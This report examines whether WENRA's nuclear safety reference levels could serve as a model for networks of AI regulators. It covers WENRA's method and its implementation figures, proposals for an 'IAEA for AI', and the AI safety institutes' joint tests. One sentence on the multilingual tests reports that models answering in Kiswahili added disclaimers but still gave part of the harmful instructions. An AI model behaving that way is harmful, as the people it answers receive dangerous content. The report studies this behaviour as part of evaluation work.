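# WENRA's nuclear safety reference levels as a model for networks of AI regulators

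## What is WENRA, and why did nuclear regulators agree on shared reference levels?

The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) is a voluntary association of the heads of Europe's national nuclear regulators. Ten of them founded it in February 1999, and regulators from nineteen countries now belong. Its main product is a set of written safety expectations, called reference levels, which the members agree to build into their national rules. One of the earliest requires the company running a nuclear plant to review the safety of the whole plant at least every ten years. WENRA has no legal power over any company.

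### National licences and international standards

Each European country licenses its own reactors. A public body, the nuclear regulator, does most of this work. It examines what a company proposes to build or run, sets conditions, sends inspectors and can order changes or a shutdown. The company remains responsible for running the plant safely, while the regulator specifies what that involves and checks that the company does it.

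A serious nuclear accident can do harm well beyond the country that licensed the plant. Luxembourg has no reactors, but France's Cattenom plant is close to its border, and France decides on the plant's licence. Luxembourg does have a joint commission on nuclear safety with France, which met for the 24th time in June 2026, as Chronicle.lu reported in *Franco-Luxembourg Joint Commission Praises Cooperation on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

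Two international arrangements addressed this problem before 1999, but neither made national rules alike. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear organisation, has published more than 200 safety standards, which record an international consensus on what a high level of safety looks like. But the standards do not bind states, and countries use them in different ways, as Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation explains in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*.

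The other arrangement, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, does bind the states that join it, but only to general duties. Experts drew it up between 1992 and 1994, in the aftermath of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chornobyl, according to the IAEA's brochure *Convention on Nuclear Safety*. It came into force in October 1996 and has 98 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. In its preamble, the parties affirm that responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the installation. They commit to fundamental principles rather than "detailed safety standards". They also meet regularly to review one another's progress, but countries can fulfil all these commitments and still have very different safety rules.

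According to the German Federal Environment Ministry's page *WENRA*, European countries developed their nuclear laws, ordinances and guidelines mostly on their own, so these differ in detail and in binding force. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, wrote that all countries apply the same main principles, but apply them differently, and that this can lead to different requirements "or even different levels of safety". Different levels of safety are the worrying possibility, but different requirements don't necessarily produce them, because two countries can have very different rules on paper and equally safe plants.

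### Judging the candidates

The ten founders headed the regulators of Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. WENRA gives two reasons for their decision to work together. National approaches had developed independently, although all drew on the IAEA standards and the Convention. The European Union had also made nuclear safety a criterion for admitting new members.

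EU enlargement was the urgent matter. Seven of the applicant countries (Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia) had nuclear plants, and most of their reactors were of Soviet design. Western governments were each asking their own regulators how safe these plants were, so the regulators decided to pool what they knew. They issued a first report in March 1999, a month after founding the association. It drew only on what members had learned from assistance programmes and bilateral contacts, and they acknowledged that for some plants this was too little to support an opinion. WENRA's fuller report, *Nuclear safety in EU candidate countries* (2000), also drew on experts' meetings with the candidates' regulators and plant operators. Nine of the ten heads of the member regulators signed it; the Swiss member took no part.

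WENRA judged that Units 1 to 4 at Kozloduy in Bulgaria had "not reached an acceptable level of safety". It found that the two Chornobyl-type reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania could not realistically match the safety of Western reactors of the same age. Hungary's Paks plant already did, and the Czech plant at Dukovany would do so once its owners had finished modernising it. WENRA also assessed the regulators. It found that Bulgaria's had too little independence and too few resources, while the Czech and Hungarian regulators compared well with Western practice.

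An EU working party drew on these findings for its recommendations to the applicant countries in the accession negotiations, and WENRA states that the countries that joined took adequate measures in response. It is harder to tell how far the report itself led to the closure of the weakest reactors. By October 2000, the Bulgarian and Slovak governments had already announced closing dates for some of the units that worried WENRA, and Lithuania had decided to shut the first Ignalina unit. WENRA recorded no such decision for Kozloduy 3 and 4 or the second Ignalina unit.

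A more awkward problem was that the experts had compared each candidate with "current Western European practices", which no agreed text defined. They relied on standards that Western countries widely applied, and left out numerical estimates of accident risk because the available studies varied too much in depth and quality. The EU's own condition had the same weakness, and applicants such as Bulgaria or Lithuania could fairly have asked which existing members met it. It required applicants to reach the "technological, regulatory and operational state-of-the-art in the Union", according to the Union's opening statements, as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International.

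### The pilot study

In November 1999, between the two versions of the candidate report, WENRA set up a working group to examine its members' own rules. *Pilot Study on Harmonisation of Reactor Safety in WENRA Countries* (WENRA, 2003) reports the results. Eight countries completed the study. Switzerland did not take part, and the Netherlands left after the first phase.

The group first defined harmonisation as "no substantial differences between countries from the safety point of view", both in the formal requirements and in what companies do at their plants. Wording and legal form can still differ. One country can put a requirement in a regulation and another in official guidance, as long as companies take equivalent measures.

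The group then chose six issues as a test, some that looked easy to compare and some that looked hard. They were:

- the company's safety policy;
- its organisation;
- how it checks and improves the plant's design;
- how it prepares for accidents more severe than the design allows for;
- its use of probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely various chains of failures are;
- its periodic safety reviews.

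The group developed reference levels because it needed a common standard for comparing eight sets of rules. The regulators chose from requirements already in force in at least one of the countries instead of writing ideal rules from scratch. They aimed for the "highest quartile", meaning rules that were among the most advanced but not always the single most advanced, and said explicitly that they did not want a compromise between existing rules. Using existing requirements was practical because a requirement in force somewhere had most probably been through consultation there and had proved workable.

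They also compared their selection with the latest IAEA standards. The IAEA was never stricter, and on four of the six issues, several reference levels went further. For severe accidents, for instance, the reference levels required some measures that the IAEA had mentioned only as examples of what some countries do.

A panel with one representative from each country graded whether each country formally required each reference level and whether all its plants had put that level into practice. Each representative presented a prepared position, with evidence where necessary, and the others questioned it. If they disagreed, the representative could consult colleagues at home, and the panel never had to vote.

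None of the eight countries met all the reference levels, although their regulators had recently told seven other countries where they fell short. Each country could be expected to miss some of the levels, because they were assembled from the better rules of all eight. The panel also accepted many of the gaps as justified, for example because a new regulation was on its way or the plant was due to close. The remaining gaps matter more, because nobody could offer a good safety reason for them, and the group said each country should address them.

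The pilot study had weaker evidence about the plants themselves. The panel had to rely on what each regulator knew about its own country's reactors, and the group warned readers to be careful with any conclusion about safety measures actually in place. The study therefore gave solid evidence that the rules differed, but it could not settle ASN's harder question of whether the levels of safety differed too. It did show that the method worked, and WENRA then carried out a much larger study, published in 2006.

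### Why the regulators kept the job national

In July 2003 the members explained why they preferred not to have the EU write one set of technical rules for everybody, in a statement that WENRA (2014) later reprinted in its *Handbook on Reactor Safety*. Their main argument was that only national regulators and their technical advisers knew the plants well enough to judge their safety. Engineers had designed and built each operating plant individually, no simple number can measure how safe it is, and a sound judgement takes years of familiarity with the plant and the technical culture around it. The members pointed out that the IAEA's review missions, in which foreign experts examine a country's regulator, took 20 to 30 times as many working days as the reviews that the European Commission was then proposing, and the visitors had still found it hard to grasp all the essentials. They added that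 separate countries can update their rules faster.

This argument has considerable merit, but it came from the regulators whose authority a European rulebook would have reduced. It is also somewhat at odds with the October 2000 report, in which most of the same regulators judged foreign reactors, though they said they were not making a detailed safety assessment of each plant. And not every member opposed EU involvement, since ASN supported two draft directives on nuclear matters proposed by the Commission.

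They agreed that each country should keep its own rules and the final say, and that the regulators should systematically compare their approaches and help one another raise their standards.

### Membership and legal character

In March 2003 the members widened WENRA's aims, making it a standing network for exchanging experience and discussing safety problems. Regulators from the countries it had assessed also joined. According to WENRA's *Harmonization of Reactor Safety* (2006), it had 17 members by January 2006, ten founders and seven from the former candidate countries. Dana Drábová, head of the Czech regulator, became chair that year. The members decided to keep "Western" in the name despite the enlargement.

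Ukraine joined WENRA in March 2015. Poland joined in November 2023, while preparing to supervise the construction of its first nuclear power plant, as the Polish regulator recounts in *From observer status to full membership* (2023), bringing the number of full members to nineteen. WENRA's *Membership* page lists thirteen more regulators as associated members or observers, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan, and of countries without nuclear power, such as Austria and Luxembourg. The Russian and Belarusian regulators are also among the thirteen, but the members stopped inviting them in spring 2022.

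WENRA's founding document is a short text, *Terms of Reference of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association* (2023), now in its sixth version. The heads of the regulators sign it, not their governments, and there is no treaty behind it. In it they "commit" to keep a common set of reference levels up to date, to strive for their adoption in national rules and to compare each country's progress. They take decisions by consensus and accept no instructions from governments or the EU. Each member "is expected", in effect, to apply these decisions, but the text contains no penalty for one that does not.

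A reference level therefore binds a company only once the country has written it into its own rules, and the regulator cannot always do that alone. WENRA noted in the pilot study that parliament, the government or the regulator issues the binding requirements, depending on the country and the type of rule. Members' independence from government also varies. Germany's member, for example, heads the nuclear safety directorate inside the Federal Environment Ministry. Members sign something closer to a professional promise to use the powers and influence they have at home. The pressure to keep that promise comes from colleagues they meet twice a year and from the association's practice of publishing its final documents.

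### The question for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Here too, a company may build a system in one country whose failure or misuse harms people in another. In this report, an AI regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce safety requirements on the companies that develop or supply such models. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, usually without power to license or ban it. The difference matters for the comparison with WENRA because WENRA's members make promises about rules that they can write, enforce or at least press their governments to change. Could the bodies that oversee AI in different countries raise and align their requirements in the same way, by identifying the better existing rules, measuring themselves against them and closing the gaps at home?

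## How do reference levels work, and how far have national rules converged?

After the pilot study, WENRA repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with all 17 countries that were then members. Its Reactor Harmonisation Working Group, a standing group of experts that still maintains the reference levels, did the work over more than two and a half years. As WENRA (2006) reported, the group covered 18 safety issues, including staff training, ageing equipment, fire protection and emergency preparedness. It picked only issues on which it expected countries to differ, so the levels were never a complete code of reactor safety. They also omitted security against attack and most of radiation protection.

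### Writing the levels

For each issue, one country wrote a first draft of the reference levels by picking out the key requirements in the latest IAEA standards and adding any important recommendations from the IAEA's guides. The other members then commented, and the group discussed whether everyone understood each level in the same way and whether they could realistically check a country's rules against it.

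In the pilot study, the regulators had started from their own better rules and then compared them with the IAEA's. Now they started from the IAEA standards. A country could still propose something stricter from its own rules, but the rule had to apply to existing reactors already, and the group had to agree, by majority vote if necessary, that adding it would benefit safety. Very few such additions got in, which WENRA attributes to rising IAEA standards and to many of its members having worked on the IAEA committees. By this stage the group was mostly turning the IAEA's existing, non-binding standards into a checklist.

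Every reference level uses the word "shall", even where the IAEA had only made a recommendation. Every country therefore has to respond to each level, although the wording doesn't bind any company.

### Grading the gaps

As in the pilot study, each country graded its own national rules and the practice at its plants. An A meant that the rules or practice met the reference level. A B meant a difference that the country could justify on safety grounds, for instance because another national rule covered the point well enough. A C meant a difference that the country should remove.

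WENRA counted laws, regulations and the regulator's official guidance as national requirements, as long as they were public and general. It did not count orders to a single company. It also excluded voluntary agreements with the industry, because nothing guaranteed that they would survive organisational change or economic pressure.

The countries then split into two groups and questioned one another's answers. A country that could not support its grade had to find more evidence or change the grade, which was set at C in the meantime. All the countries later met to fix wording that had caused trouble, and each assessed itself again against the final text.

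The panels became stricter over the 18-month process. At first they accepted national rules that were broadly similar to a reference level, but they struggled to do so consistently, so they began to look for the level's key words. They usually gave a C when a key word was missing. At the end, all the countries revised their earlier answers to meet the stricter test.

There were about 290 levels. Across all countries and levels, 55% of the grades for national rules were As, 4% were Bs and 41% were Cs. For the plants, 88% of the grades were As, and the rest were split evenly between Bs and Cs. The gap between rules and plants was widest for safety policy, where only about 30% of countries formally required the levels but nearly all plants followed them.

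As in the pilot study, the figures for plants are weaker evidence than those for rules. If the plant figures are roughly right, much of the remaining work was to write into the rules what companies were already doing. This is still useful because a company can drop a voluntary practice when money is short, but having the practices already in place limited how much the new rules could improve safety.

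WENRA reported these results for all the countries together and called the grades "a working tool, and not a comparison between countries". A C grade could mean that a country lacked the whole level or only one key word. Several members later gave their own starting figures in a progress report (WENRA, 2011). The Czech Republic had found inconsistencies on 172 of 288 levels, Germany had 90 Cs for its rules, and Slovakia had 85 levels to address. Bulgaria, which had recently renewed its nuclear regulations, had already covered about 240 levels.

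### From a reference level to a national rule

Under level E 8.2, when engineers analyse an accident that a plant's design must be able to handle, they must assume that the worst single failure happens as well, for example that a pump the plant needs does not start. After discussions with stakeholders, WENRA (2007) clarified that engineers need not assume the failure of a passive component, such as a pipe, if they can justify leaving it out.

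Romania's regulator, CNCAN, included the levels on this issue and three others in its *Nuclear Safety Requirements on the Design of Nuclear Power Plants*, which it issued in 2010. It also told the plant's operator to reassess compliance with the reference levels during the next full safety review, which was under way at the end of that year.

Other countries adopted the levels in different ways, according to WENRA. Finland planned to put them into its regulatory guides almost unchanged. Belgium's existing regulation mainly covered radiation protection, so its regulator drafted a new one that followed the structure of the reference levels. Britain's regulator revised the guides its staff use and adopted the levels as "relevant good practice", which British law requires companies to meet. All three approaches count as transposition, although the resulting texts differ in legal force.

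### Revisions and deadlines

In December 2005 the heads of the regulators promised to bring their national rules up to the reference levels by 2010. Each country published an action plan for its Cs, and WENRA followed progress every year.

Meanwhile, WENRA revised the levels. It had invited comments on the 2006 text and received 177 on specific levels and 65 general ones. Most of the technical comments came from ENISS, a group of European nuclear operators. According to the European Nuclear Society's *Safety at nuclear plants*, ENISS also complained that WENRA's companion reports on waste and decommissioning were imbalanced compared with the reactor report, and that the deadline for comments was barely feasible. WENRA amended the reactor levels in 2007, completely rethinking two issues on plant design, and later said that the dialogue with operators had improved the project. It revised the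 levels again in 2008, mainly to follow a new IAEA standard on management systems, after which there were 295.

By the end of 2010, only the United Kingdom reported that its rules fully incorporated the reference levels. Slovenia had only five levels left to cover, all on training, and Switzerland had covered about 80% of the set. France, Germany, Hungary and Slovakia had drafts that still needed consultation or approval. Sweden said it would miss the deadline, mostly because of a merger of two authorities and changes in the law. WENRA noted that in some countries the government or parliament has the final say, and admitted that the project had taken far more time and staff than expected.

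The next revision followed the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011. WENRA had a draft ready for consultation by November 2013 (*RHWG Report on updated RLs*, 2013) and published the final version in September 2014. At the time, its members supervised 136 power reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators group responds to Fukushima*. The new set had 342 levels, 101 of them new or changed. It included a new issue on natural hazards and stronger requirements for events worse than those a plant's basic design covers, including accidents affecting several reactors on one site. It also required plants to have an independent way of removing heat that would still work after an extreme natural event. Members set a target date of 2017.

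This time they organised a more formal peer review of the 101 levels, described in WENRA's *Peer Review of the Implementation of the 2014 Safety Reference Levels* (2018). Each country graded its rules as they stood at the end of October 2015. Experts from other countries read the assessments, sent written questions and discussed the answers at three meetings in 2016. These discussions often took longer than the hour set aside for each country at each meeting. Austria, an observer without nuclear power, coordinated one of the three review groups. Countries often had to lower the number of levels they claimed to have implemented, usually only slightly, which suggests that unchecked self-assessments are somewhat generous.

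Most members missed the target date. WENRA's *Status of the Implementation of the 2014 Safety Reference Levels* (2018) shows that on 1 January 2018 only three of the 17 reporting countries had every level in their published rules. WENRA still said that most members had finished or were close to finishing. That is fair only if "close" includes countries missing up to a tenth of the levels, and even then only nine of the 17 had finished or were close.

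The 2020 revision addressed issues that the Fukushima revision had not covered. It added leadership to the levels on management, and obsolete equipment to the levels on ageing. It also extended the levels on fire to all hazards inside a plant, and the levels on natural hazards to all external hazards. This brought the total to 362 reference levels.

### The figures for 1 January 2026

On 1 January 2026 the countries were missing 147 levels between them, according to WENRA's *Preliminary Status of the Implementation of the 2020 Safety Reference Levels* (2026). That is less than 3% of all combinations of country and level. The table compares the gaps with those of 2018. Its country names are inferred from the order of the bars in WENRA's charts, which is assumed to be alphabetical and to omit Italy, whose plants closed long ago. A footnote about Lithuania in the 2018 chart fits this order.

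| Country | Levels missing on 1 January 2018 (of 342) | Levels missing on 1 January 2026 (of 362) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 60 | 0 |
| Bulgaria | 3 | 3 |
| Czech Republic | 0 | 2 |
| Finland | 11 | 0 |
| France | 123 | 13 |
| Germany | 31 | 25 |
| Hungary | 20 | 8 |
| Lithuania | 64 | 60 |
| Netherlands | 26 | 0 |
| Romania | 87 | 5 |
| Slovakia | 36 | 0 |
| Slovenia | 0 | 2 |
| Spain | 9 | 1 |
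| Sweden | 50 | 5 |
| Switzerland | 42 | 23 |
| Ukraine | 98 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 660 | 147 |

In these figures, a level counts as implemented once a country has published a regulation or official recommendation that covers it. A published rule counts even if companies have a transition period before it takes effect, but a finished draft does not, even if it is only waiting for parliament. The figures do not cover what happens at the plants.

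These figures are also each country's own assessment. WENRA calls them preliminary because members have not finished checking one another's answers on the 2020 levels. It gave the same warning a year earlier in its *Preliminary Status of the Implementation of the 2020 Safety Reference Levels* (2025). Judging by the 2016 peer review, some of the zeros may prove wrong when checked.

More than half of the remaining gaps belong to Lithuania and Germany, which no longer run any power reactors. In 2018 WENRA noted that only 30 of Lithuania's 64 missing levels still mattered for its closed plant at Ignalina. A country can therefore have many gaps in the table with little effect on safety. France's 2018 figure is more informative, because France was missing 123 levels and the Fukushima revision had changed or added only 101. At least 22 of its gaps therefore concerned older levels, seven years after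 the first deadline.

Members never quite finish aligning their national rules with the reference levels, partly because the levels keep being revised. At their autumn 2025 meeting in Bath, members heard that work to remove duplication and overlap from the levels had made significant progress. According to WENRA (2025), this work was due to finish in early 2026, when WENRA would freeze the levels to give national rules a stable basis.

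### Other pressures on national rules

National rules have clearly moved closer to the reference levels since 2006, but WENRA was not the only cause. The EU adopted a directive on nuclear safety in 2009 and strengthened it in 2014. Member states had to write the changes into national law by August 2017, the same year as WENRA's own target, according to a European Commission report on EU Monitor. Belgium used a single new regulation to adopt both the reference levels and parts of the 2009 directive, so its changes are hard to attribute to one or the other.

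WENRA and the European Union have influenced each other. In the preamble to the directive, the European Union (2009) called it useful to build on WENRA's work, and the 2014 changes took account of WENRA's requirements. After Fukushima, the European Commission and ENSREG, a group of European nuclear regulators, ran "stress tests" of how well plants would withstand extreme events. ENSREG then asked WENRA to write reference levels in certain areas. The amended directive also requires topical peer reviews, in which experts from EU countries examine one safety subject across the Union, as ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews* explains. A review of ageing plants fed into the 2020 reference levels.

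The best evidence that WENRA itself had an effect comes from changes that EU nuclear safety law cannot explain. Romania issued rules incorporating three issues in 2006, three years before the first directive. Switzerland is outside the EU, and its regulator published 20 new guidelines between 2007 and 2010, which helped to close many of its gaps. But Switzerland had a new Nuclear Energy Act and had to rewrite its ordinances and guidelines anyway. It also has more gaps left than any other country in the table that still runs reactors, which may suggest that EU law helps countries close their remaining gaps, although one country is not enough to show this.

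Most likely, WENRA gave regulators a detailed text and a reason to compare themselves with it, while EU law and national reforms provided much of the legal force and many of the opportunities. The operators claim some credit for what happened at the plants. ENISS argued that the 88% figure of 2006 showed companies had always acted on their own initiative. WENRA agreed that some had, but added that companies also respond to what their regulator expects, even when no published rule requires it.

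### Safer plants and shared licences

WENRA's 2011 report recorded changes at some plants. Belgium's operator had completed 15 of the actions it had planned on 35 levels, and Germany's plants had put into practice all but two of the 28 levels they had been missing. Hungary was introducing guidelines for severe accidents one reactor at a time. These are real safety measures, but they don't show how much the risk of an accident fell, and WENRA said from the start that its study could not be used to compare the overall safety of plants. The study also didn't compare how regulators enforce their rules, and two regulators can apply the same requirement quite differently.

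Opponents of nuclear power raise a more basic objection. Greens/EFA's *The European "Stress test" for Nuclear Power Plants* (2011), a study on the website of the Green group in the European Parliament, stresses that every nuclear plant operates with some probability of a core melt. The study was aimed at the stress tests, but the point applies equally to reference levels, which can lower that probability but not eliminate it.

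In October 2026 the World Nuclear Association, which represents nuclear companies, was still calling for internationally aligned regulation. After twenty years of harmonisation, a company approved in one WENRA country still has no right to build the same reactor in another. The reference levels apply to existing reactors and were not designed to provide that right. When WENRA studied safety objectives for new reactors in 2009, it said it did not intend to write reference levels for them or to benchmark designs.

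In spring 2026 WENRA's members moved closer to what the industry wants by approving the arrangements for EN-GARDE, a scheme for assessing reactor designs together, with the American AP1000 reactor as the pilot case. According to WENRA (2026), the aim is to help regulators use one another's assessments and to make national licensing more efficient, which implies that each country would still issue its own licence. The members also planned to discuss a review of WENRA's strategy at their autumn 2026 meeting, which the Spanish regulator hosted in Madrid, as CSN (2026) reported.

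## Who has proposed a similar network for AI, and what exists already?

No author appears to have proposed WENRA as a model for AI, though many have borrowed from other parts of nuclear governance. Ten governments and regional bodies already test AI models together through a network they run.

### Proposals that borrow from nuclear governance

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some deal with international institutions, often the IAEA, and Hatz cites ten that discuss it as a model. Others deal with safety regulation inside one country and look to national bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An association of national regulators falls between the two groups, which may be why nobody has used one as a model for AI.

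People who want an "IAEA for AI" are usually interested in the agency's inspectors as well as its safety standards. The inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. Hatz lists Cha (2024) among those who see useful functions in the IAEA, such as setting standards and promoting safe use. Cha also warns that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material.

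*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a plan whose early stages look rather like WENRA. The AI safety institutes would start by testing the same generation of models and comparing what they learn. They would agree on the best way to run a particular test, and each country would then build that method into its own rules. Belfield calls the result a standard, and it has much in common with a reference level. International summits would handle broader questions, such as how much risk is too much.

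The later stages of the plan are far more ambitious. The institutes' network and the summits would grow into an International AI Agency, which would write standards and monitor whether countries and companies followed them. At first the agency would only check that companies had published the documents they promised. Later it would monitor data centres remotely, and eventually it might send inspectors. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without a certified regulatory regime from importing the most advanced AI chips. That would give countries a much stronger reason to comply than WENRA members have, since a member that misses a deadline faces only uncomfortable questions from the others.

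Belfield thinks chips could work as a lever because so few companies make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But Belfield concedes the plan would be much less appealing if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let developers manage without huge concentrations of chips.

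Belfield's comparison of shared testing methods to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety" is also confused, because the IAEA's safeguards are there to detect weapons programmes. Its safety missions visit a country only when invited. States have accepted compulsory foreign inspection to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but much less of it to make reactors safer, so the IAEA is weaker evidence than it seems that states would accept compulsory inspection for AI safety.

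Two other proposals resemble WENRA in some respects. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation, modelled on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. As Belfield describes it, this organisation would certify jurisdictions, while an "IAEA for AI" would monitor companies and their facilities. WENRA also examines countries' rules, but its members examine one another and nobody issues a certificate. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), as Hatz summarises it, proposes that member states each regulate frontier AI at home, as countries in WENRA do with nuclear safety, and share the benefits widely. Unlike WENRA, the group would also restrict the supply of essential inputs, such as chips, to countries outside it.

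Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, focus more on regulation within each country. They compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, where public authorities decide how much risk is acceptable, companies must show that they stay within that limit, and inspectors check that they do. A nuclear company that doesn't meet these requirements can lose its licence.

AI companies were still setting their own limits when Behrens and Özcan surveyed them in late 2024, and the limits differed. If a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic's policy was to stop developing it, while OpenAI's was to withhold its release but continue development. Behrens and Özcan want governments to set limits that bind companies under national law, ideally after agreeing internationally on which risks matter most. They want independent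 bodies to check that companies comply.

This would give each country the kind of regulator that WENRA's method requires, but it would not make the countries' limits alike. In Behrens and Özcan's nuclear examples, the American regulator sets a numerical limit on the chance of reactor core damage, the French regulator sets a stricter limit, and the British regulator relies less on numbers and judges each plant individually. Behrens and Özcan credit the International Nuclear Regulators Association, a separate body from WENRA, with helping to harmonise standards between countries.

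### The case against an "IAEA for AI"

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, accepts that international inspectors provide valuable information, but points out that they have little power to act on it. When the IAEA found Iran in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it could only report the matter to the UN Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations eventually led to a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew two years later.

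The organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons has the same weakness. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but the Security Council blocked anything stronger, with Russia backing Syria and holding a veto. Wasil also notes that the IAEA's founders had seen atomic bombs used in war and largely agreed about the danger, while experts still disagree about whether, when and how advanced AI would threaten global security.

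On this last point, Belfield replies that the leading governments already agree, to a remarkable degree, that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing models will provide better evidence than speculation. This is a fair reply, but governments can agree that a risk exists and still disagree about what they would give up to reduce it.

A network of regulators would avoid some of these difficulties. It would not need the Security Council or a treaty, because each member would enforce its own rules under its own country's law. The members would also need less agreement about the danger, since two regulators can adopt the same testing requirement for different reasons.

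A network like WENRA would not solve the problem that worries Wasil most, how to verify that no country is secretly running a project it has promised not to run. WENRA's self-assessments work only if a regulator is willing to reveal its gaps. A major power could also leave such a network at least as easily as the United States left the Iran deal.

### The institutes' network and its joint tests

The network of AI safety institutes, the starting point of Belfield's plan, first met in November 2024. Its ten members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but China is not a member.

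At the first meeting, the participants promised to share research findings, test results and technical tools "as appropriate". In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considered what that should mean for the British and American institutes, whose countries are home to leading AI companies. Thurnherr concluded that the institutes could safely share standards for testing and risk management, and definitions of an AI incident. They should not by default share test results for unreleased models, because a leak could help competitors or make companies less willing to cooperate. This is encouraging for a WENRA-style arrangement, which mostly requires members to exchange written standards rather than company secrets.

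The members have published three joint testing exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the documents to record what each institute did in each exercise. This produced 29 records rather than 30, because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. They found no later published exercise.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024. Its results covered Swahili and Yoruba, although the documents show no African role in that analysis.

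The second exercise, in February 2025, tested models on cybersecurity and on safety in different languages. For the language tests, Singapore ran the models in ten languages on its own platform, wrote the guide for the people judging the answers and led the analysis. Kenya's institute judged and analysed the answers in Kiswahili, and Canada's did the same for Cantonese and Farsi. Models answering in Kiswahili sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

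In July 2025 the network's members, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Kenya's researchers designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but according to the documents, the lead institute ran them. The software that scored the agents' work was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network, so no Indian member was there to catch the errors in Telugu and Hindi.

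Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading an exercise always ran the models too. Australia also ran tests in the second and third exercises, as did France, South Korea and the EU in the third. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any exercise. A shortage of money cannot fully explain this, because Canada is a rich country, and the documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

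They worry that an institute can contribute a lot to a shared test without becoming able to run one by itself. That would also matter in a network of regulators, where each member has to judge what companies in its own country are doing. WENRA had less of this problem because most of its members had been inspecting their own reactors for decades.

The joint tests also differ from WENRA's work in that the institutes compared how AI models behaved, while the nuclear regulators compared their own countries' rules. The network could become very good at testing without changing any country's legal requirements. Its new name, which refers to measurement, evaluation and science, fits this narrower role.

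### Who can compel an AI company?

Most of the institutes cannot set rules for companies and depend on the companies' goodwill for access to models. Thurnherr warns that if a company loses trust in an institute, it may withhold information unless the law requires it to share.

The EU's member of the network differs from the others. It is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). For these models, the EU has therefore chosen a single European rulebook, which is roughly what WENRA's members argued against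 in 2003. In a network of AI regulators, the Commission would probably hold one seat, whereas national regulators from EU countries hold more than a dozen in WENRA.

The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, has no federal regulator for frontier AI. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, each of which would create such a regulator inside the Commerce Department, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The American institute can help write a good testing standard, but no federal body can currently promise to make companies follow it.

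### The declarations of 2026

In September 2026, the leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments and regional organisations to "further develop and coordinate common standards" and to share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Such an institution would be much closer to the IAEA than to WENRA.

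The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). That week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the UK's upcoming G20 presidency.

Britain, France and Japan were then among the signatories of a declaration made in Paris on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which common technical standards and testing methods would support. The signatories recognise that the institutes' network can help make test results comparable, and agree to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format.

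Parts of the declaration would suit a WENRA-style arrangement. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which leaves the final decision with each country. But the companies help to build the common framework as full partners, while nuclear operators could only comment on reference levels that the regulators had written. The declaration also contains no deadline and no request for countries to compare their rules with the standards. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that it has no means of enforcement.

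Published lists of the signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Canadian prime minister's office named six countries and ten companies and said others could still join, Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

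The table compares the network's members with the signatories. It uses the September list as first published and, for Paris, the longer Dutch list of countries.

| Member of the institutes' network | Documented as running models in a joint test | Signed the September call | Signed the Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada | No | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | No |
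| France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kenya | No | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States | Yes | No | No |

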